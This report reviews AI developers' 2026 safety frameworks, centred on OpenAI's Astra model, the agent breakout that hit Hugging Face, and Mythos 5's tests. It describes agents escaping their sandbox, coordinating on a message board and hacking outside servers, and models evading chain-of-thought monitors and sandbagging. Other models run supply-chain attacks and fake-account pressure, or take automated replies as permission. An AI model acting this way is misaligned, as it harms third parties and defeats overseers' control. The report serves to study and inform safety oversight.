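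By September, OpenAI accepted that its framework required such safeguards for its newest model, Astra, even for internal use. In the system card, it cited Astra's hacking skill and "ability to act autonomously". This is consistent with the reading it gave in February and does not resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's critics asked whether one of its models had met the Critical criteria before the company raised the question itself. In late July, after OpenAI models in a security test had attacked Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that "it looks awfully like" the model involved had met them. Johnston agreed. OpenAI maintained that its models before Astra, including the most capable of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, were only High.

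On 7 August, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it had concluded "last night", from expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. It gave no scores, so outsiders had almost nothing to check, but they learned of the possibility within a day of OpenAI's conclusion and almost four weeks before the release. They had learned of GPT-5.3-Codex's classification on the day it launched.

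Because of the uncertainty, OpenAI also paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out complete, novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

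OpenAI gave much more evidence this time:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days along the way.
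- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system that together gave an ordinary user full control.

OpenAI did not say which condition Astra had met. The evidence in the post fits the first better, but not completely.

| Part of the definition | Evidence in the 1 September post | Fit |
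| --- | --- | --- |
| Working zero-day exploits | Two zero-days in the second test, plus new exploits for a browser and an operating system | Strong |
| Many hardened real-world critical systems | One browser and one operating system, both unnamed, and the browser engine used in the tests | Partial |
| No human intervention | Experts led the main assessments, and OpenAI didn't say how much they helped | Unclear |
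| Complete, novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Attacks on single machines, with no account of the goals Astra received | Weak |

In its own summary, OpenAI said Astra could do this "without a person guiding each step", a weaker claim than "without human intervention". Still, the zero-days are hard to dismiss, since Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI said it was reporting the two from the second test to the software's maintainers, who will be able to confirm them. The classification may have helped advertise Astra, since OpenAI sells its security skills to defenders, but OpenAI also had to delay parts of Astra's development and release to prepare stronger safeguards.

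### Outside tests of Astra's hacking ability

Irregular also tested Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on average in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the scenarios in the same series, although Irregular may have changed the set since then.

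But Astra was hardly better than its predecessors at avoiding detection. It scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, compared with 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex seven months earlier. A model that is excellent at breaking in but no better at hiding is a much greater threat to organisations that don't monitor their networks than to those that do. Matin had said something similar about weaker models in December.

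The best evidence on the second Critical condition came three months after the release. On 1 December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built the network with a security company and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Nobody had deliberately built in a way to break through it. The models began with network access but no login details, and their only instruction was to take administrative control of the research division's systems.

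Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Succeeding in 11 out of 11 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, but the difference from Sol is far too large to be luck. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In April, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's weakly defended corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

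Zero Energy comes much closer than OpenAI's own published evidence to the complete, novel attack on a hardened target that the second condition describes. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. But several details made the task easier than a real attack:

- An error in the network's setup gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.
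- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was responding to alerts.
- AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. With those caveats, OpenAI's claim that Astra was a large step up in hacking ability has held up. It is less certain that Astra meets every part of the Critical definition, but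 that probably matters less to defenders than the increase in ability.

### How OpenAI could release a Critical model

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether to release a model based on the risk that remains after safeguards. Astra's Critical rating describes what it can do without safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that with them it was safe enough to release. This would have surprised readers in September who remembered that Axios had described Critical in December as the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly".

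Most people therefore received a product quite different from the model that OpenAI and AISI had tested for hacking. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced hacking capabilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later. The general version could review code for security problems but refused requests such as writing a demonstration exploit. With Astra, OpenAI reversed its default from February, when logged-in users had started with access to the advanced capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex and could lose it.

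OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. In the company's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time against Astra (1 − 0.915^10), and more than 99% of the time against Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate monitors and avoid a ban. The calculation only shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

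OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate users' harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would block some useful work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

Some of the monitoring depends on reading Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this kind of monitoring had become less reliable. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in ordinary text, so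 it thought the problem was mostly limited to simpler tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the launch. But it makes the decision to release depend more heavily on Astra staying within its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged this, calling the model's alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. No outside body had to agree that the two together were enough.

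### Did Astra stay within bounds?

OpenAI's best-known evidence that Astra would stay within bounds came from a test the company designed after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and also planted an easier target in the surrounding test system. A model could get an answer by attacking that system, which was not part of its task. Sol attacked it in about 56% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra honestly solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

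UK AISI seems to have found the opposite. It reported on its website that, in its September evaluation, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". These were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

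| | OpenAI's test | UK AISI's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Extremely hard or impossible hacking exercises | Difficult simulated hacking challenges after earlier attempts had failed |
| Off-limits target | Two services planted in the test system | Simulated open-source projects on the internet |
| Instructions about scope | The model had to infer that the services were off limits | In the main version, no mention of whether the internet was allowed |
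| Environment | A simulated test system | Other AI models wrote all the responses to the model's actions |
| Safeguards against hacking | Not blocking | Off |
| Sol | About 56% attacked | 6.3% completed an attack |
| Astra | None attacked | 29.2% completed an attack |

Both results can be true, because Astra may have learned not to tamper with a test's own systems but not learned to treat other people's software the same way. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match its planted-target test, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training could have carried over better to one situation than to the other.

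Differences in skill may also explain part of AISI's result, because AISI counted completed attacks. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol completed a fifth of its attempts while Astra completed nearly all of its own. Their scores would be about 6% and 29%, even though they were equally likely to attempt one. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because AISI also reported that Astra engaged more often than Sol in unsanctioned attack activity generally, which included creating fake identities and posting comments disputing accurate security reviews.

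Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. According to earlier AISI figures in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% and 29.2% figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so they shouldn't be treated as a trend.

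Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The most serious reason to doubt AISI's result is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could be hurt, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI did not think this objection was conclusive, because models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that they were simulated.

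The same doubt applies to the results that favour Astra. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

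So AISI's findings do not contradict OpenAI's planted-target result, but they do count against its broader claim that Astra was "far more likely" than Sol to remain within its authorised scope. OpenAI found support for that claim when it re-ran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But AISI found a kind of task on which Astra was clearly worse, and this matters because the harm would fall on people outside the test.

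The software security company Socket criticised OpenAI in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* for leaving these findings out of its launch announcement. OpenAI had published AISI's early results on launch day, but deep in the system card. Its shorter safety overview described Astra as better aligned than Sol and did not mention the simulated attacks. Six days later OpenAI added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

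## The 2026 agent incidents and other harms outside the tracked categories

Less than two months before OpenAI released Astra, agents running on two of its other models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI had listed hacking as a danger since 2023, so in one sense it had predicted this. But its safeguards against hacking mostly assumed that a person would be misusing the model, and nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face.

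### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises that OpenAI later reused to test Astra. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

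The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found a way to leave one another messages on it. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

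Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the same service. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers.

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others.

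OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to agents looking for solutions online. METR's investigators thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By then, agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check whether they had got it honestly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

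Some agents carried on after noting in their reasoning that the attack was probably out of scope. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free model use. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. The investigators stand by their conclusions. But the scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so most of what the public knows about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

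### The warnings before July

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments and failed to act on others. The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing at the time |
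| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this | The warning did not lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed late on 4 July, and the next day staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaws; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
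| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face found the attack first. On 16 July it disclosed that it had contained an intrusion by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

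A lack of alerts was only part of the problem. In June the security tool worked and staff found the right evaluation but let it continue. OpenAI hasn't explained that decision. Suspicious network activity may not have looked alarming because it came from a hacking test. The leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board, though other staff had already seen it.

### Did OpenAI miss the danger?

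OpenAI had named most parts of the danger. Hacking was a tracked category, and long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were research categories. OpenAI had also published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in May 2026, which covers loss of control. OpenAI doesn't seem to have anticipated in its public lists that hundreds of agents would organise themselves into a joint attack, but specialists hadn't necessarily expected this either. One outside investigator titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

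OpenAI's larger mistake was how it guarded against the dangers it had named. When it treated a model as High for hacking, its most visible safeguards were refusals, conversation monitors, and identity checks on users, which make sense if the attacker is a customer. ExploitGym involved no customer, and OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. Testers need to do this, but it left OpenAI relying almost entirely on the test environment's isolation to contain models it was asking to hack.

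The Preparedness Framework contained some protection against the model itself. The outside critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it "probably" required safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used a High cyber model internally on a large scale. It is unclear whether a test run would count as such use. OpenAI had argued in February that the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and that long-range autonomy had no threshold because it was a research category.

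The same gap affected monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning in the evaluations that led to the attack. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was therefore testing a model for a dangerous capability on its own list without monitoring whether it would use that capability on its own initiative.

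OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve at least some of its monitors, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A fairer test came on 20 September, when another model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

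OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut the rate at which models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. That might still not be enough when thousands of agents run at once, because a single agent was able to start the message board. If 2% of 20,000 agents would attack without these protections, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 400 to 4.

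### Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led to others. On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Both companies blamed misconfigured tests, so their models may have had to defeat fewer barriers than OpenAI's did.

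In UK AISI's own tests that July, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project unrelated to its task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning, the model claimed that the people it was targeting were simulated.

The researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation to find out whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction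 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers thought it may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

These results matter for how developers write their lists, because capability thresholds describe what a model can do, while the harm here also depended on what the model tended to do when it was stuck. Questioning a model about its limits is evidently a poor way to discover that tendency. The results also suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning can fail, because a monitor may accept a bad justification. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in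 Anthropic's own incident.

The 2026 incidents required a model that could hack and would do so without permission. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework set thresholds for that combination. OpenAI had thresholds for hacking but none for models that act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic's policy covered such models but had no threshold for hacking.

### From misuse to unauthorised action

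On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed "a broader approach" that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. It said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that most of the framework dated from 2023, when models were much further from its Critical thresholds.

OpenAI's new measures treat misuse and unauthorised action as separate problems. The differences between them explain why a safeguard against one may do little to prevent the other.

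| | Misuse | Unauthorised action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts it | A person who wants to cause harm | The model, without instructions to do so |
| When it can start | When someone harmful gets access to the model | As soon as the model can use tools, including in training |
| What testers need to know | How much the model could help an attacker | What the model does when it is stuck, tempted or working with other agents |
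| Main protections | Refusals, checks on users, limited access | Isolation, monitoring of the model's actions, alignment training |

The two can overlap. A thief who stole OpenAI's research model would have had a very capable hacking tool, and better isolation also helps prevent theft. But a framework that mainly decides whether to release a model comes too late to prevent unauthorised actions during a test.

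After July, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. By November, it was training its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)).

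OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it had also just found that Astra might be Critical. So the August pause doesn't show that unauthorised action alone would have made OpenAI stop.

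After the model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This case is clearer because the model's unauthorised action interrupted development without anyone first deciding that the model had crossed a new capability threshold.

OpenAI then delayed a product for a similar reason. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI named the model as an example of one it had held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

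Holding back a nearly finished model is expensive, which makes OpenAI's concern more believable. But outsiders can't tell what standard the company applied. OpenAI had released the original Astra even though UK AISI's early results showed it carrying out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The company hasn't published how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope or what rate would have been acceptable. The newer model may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter in the few weeks between the two decisions.

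A rewritten Preparedness Framework would be the obvious place to set such a standard, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one as of late November 2026, more than three months after announcing the rewrite.

OpenAI has since made a broader proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed each set level, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first level, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

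These levels would measure general ability instead of ability in a particular domain. This suits unauthorised action because a model could cause harm in an area nobody had listed. OpenAI's preferred starting measure is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and miss some gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

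### The inquiries

The best-known federal inquiry is by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The disclosure therefore can't have caused the investigation, although the FTC may since have added the incident to its questions.

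The Senate inquiry followed the disclosure. Senator Josh Hawley opened it in September specifically to examine the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). California sued OpenAI two months later. Members of Congress were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by early August.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be allowed to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Investigators with that access could check OpenAI's explanation that training had rewarded some of the cheating. They would also need OpenAI's records of how staff handled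 the warnings in May and June, which METR's first investigation did not cover.

### Grok and the sexualised images

Another harm began around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. This involved no hacking or advanced capability. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

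xAI did have a safety framework. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) concentrated on malicious use that could cause catastrophic harm, such as biological and chemical weapons or major cyberattacks, and on loss of control. Sexual images made without a person's consent fell outside that focus. Yet xAI could hardly have been unaware that people might use an image generator this way, since others had used similar tools to make such images for years. It had itself launched a "spicy" mode for adult content in August 2025.

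Regulators acted under laws that don't depend on a developer's list of dangerous capabilities, so they didn't have to show that Grok had crossed a capability threshold. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. California's attorney general also began an investigation. The investigations concerned illegal images and whether the companies had done enough to protect people.

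There are good reasons not to add such images to a list like OpenAI's tracked categories. A capability threshold is useful when nobody is sure whether a model can do something dangerous, but nobody doubted that Grok could make the images. The harm depended on whether xAI had chosen adequate safeguards. Developers who tracked every serious harm would also have less time for the rare ones that could kill thousands of people.

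But a list limited to catastrophes can mislead people about how safe a product is. SB 53 and OpenAI's framework both set very high thresholds for severe harm, which thousands of separate injuries to privacy and dignity may never meet. The Hugging Face attack didn't meet California's definition of a reportable incident either. The EU Code is broader. It mentions child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among the further risks developers should consider, but it doesn't require risk tiers for them.

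A separate list would probably work better. A developer of image tools could commit to testing before release whether ordinary users can make sexual images of real people, publish the failure rate, and say when it would switch the feature off. xAI could have run that test without expertise in weapons or hacking, and the test would have been far more relevant to the people in those photographs than anything in xAI's catastrophic-risk framework.

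## How developers' lists compare with one another and with outside evaluations

xAI was not unusual in having a safety framework that left out sexualised images. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve developers and found that most concentrate on CBRN weapons, advanced hacking and advanced autonomous behaviour. Intimate images made without consent and unlawful surveillance get less attention. Eleven of the twelve developers name biological threats, but only three (Google, NVIDIA and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates) name manipulation. A few add less common domains. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination on a large scale, and Cohere lists child sexual exploitation.

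These counts cover only the headings. Two developers can name the same domain and promise very different things about it.

### The current lists

No Chinese company is among the twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Zhipu and MiniMax promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made that promise nor published a framework. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote with Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes the framework's proposed "red lines", at which development or release should stop, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings.

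In the table, "binding" means the framework sets a level of capability and requires a response when a model reaches it. "Exploratory" means the developer has set a level but warns that it may change substantially. "Monitored" means the developer tests for the danger or studies it without setting a level.

| Framework | CBRN | Cyber | AI research automation | Loss of control | Manipulation | Other |
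| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Binding for biological and chemical; monitored for nuclear and radiological | Binding | Binding | Monitored | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Binding for biological and chemical; monitored for nuclear and radiological | Binding | Binding, as part of loss of control | Binding, exploratory | Monitored | Absent |
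| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (26 May 2026) | Binding for biological and chemical | Monitored | Binding | Binding | Absent | Absent |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding, exploratory | Absent |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (as listed in February 2026) | Binding for biological and chemical | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
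| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Binding | Binding | Absent | Binding | Absent | Absent |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, version 1.0 (2025) | Proposed for biological and chemical | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Collusion between AI agents |

Meta may have changed its list since February 2026. The last row is a proposal for developers in general, which is easier to make broad than a list written by a company that has to delay its own products.

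The companies differ most on manipulation. Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind introduced version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025 (Google DeepMind, *The Frontier Safety Framework*). That version covered models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A company representative said Google DeepMind had developed tests for this, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

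Google and OpenAI may disagree less about the danger of manipulation than their lists suggest. Google argues in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so very costly protection against theft of the model is not worthwhile. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Google therefore applies lighter safeguards to a slow, reversible harm, while OpenAI leaves it off its main list.

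Google and OpenAI have thresholds for cyber operations, but Anthropic still had none when it held back Mythos Preview. Bengio and colleagues record that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had cyber operations "under assessment". Google's threshold covers models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". This is hard for an outsider to apply because it depends on a forecast of what attackers will do. OpenAI's Critical level describes particular feats, such as writing working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, so UK AISI's tests could give fairly direct evidence of whether a model has reached it.

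Google's loss-of-control level covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out" their significantly undermining human control. When a model reaches this level, Google regularly assesses its risks, including those from use inside the company. Google requires an acceptable result for external release and high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In a similar case at Google, whether an acceptable result was required would depend largely on whether the test counted as high-risk internal deployment.

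The table makes OpenAI look less careful about loss of control than it now is. By November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and it had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe). It had not yet put these practices into a new Preparedness Framework, so it could abandon them more easily than if it had promised to keep them.

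OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have levels for AI that automates AI research, while Meta and xAI have none. Google's lower level applies only after a model "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, so any advance warning has to come from the earlier alerts that Google sets for itself. Google may judge whether a model has reached this level partly from records of its own progress, which outsiders can't see.

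Listing a domain also doesn't guarantee a public warning. If a model reaches one of Google's critical levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities. It says only that it may consider telling other organisations.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Four groups of criteria count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

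They read only the frameworks and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "may consider".

| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% |

The last row describes a hypothetical framework that matches the best developer on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so developers could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices. It would still get less than half the available marks for identifying risks, because no developer does well on some of the criteria.

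All twelve developers scored 10% or less on looking for unknown kinds of danger. Amazon and G42 suggested that their testers might come across new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but no framework described a process for finding them. In version 3.1 of its framework, published after the study, Google promises to keep assessing whether other domains could be dangerous but gives few details of how.

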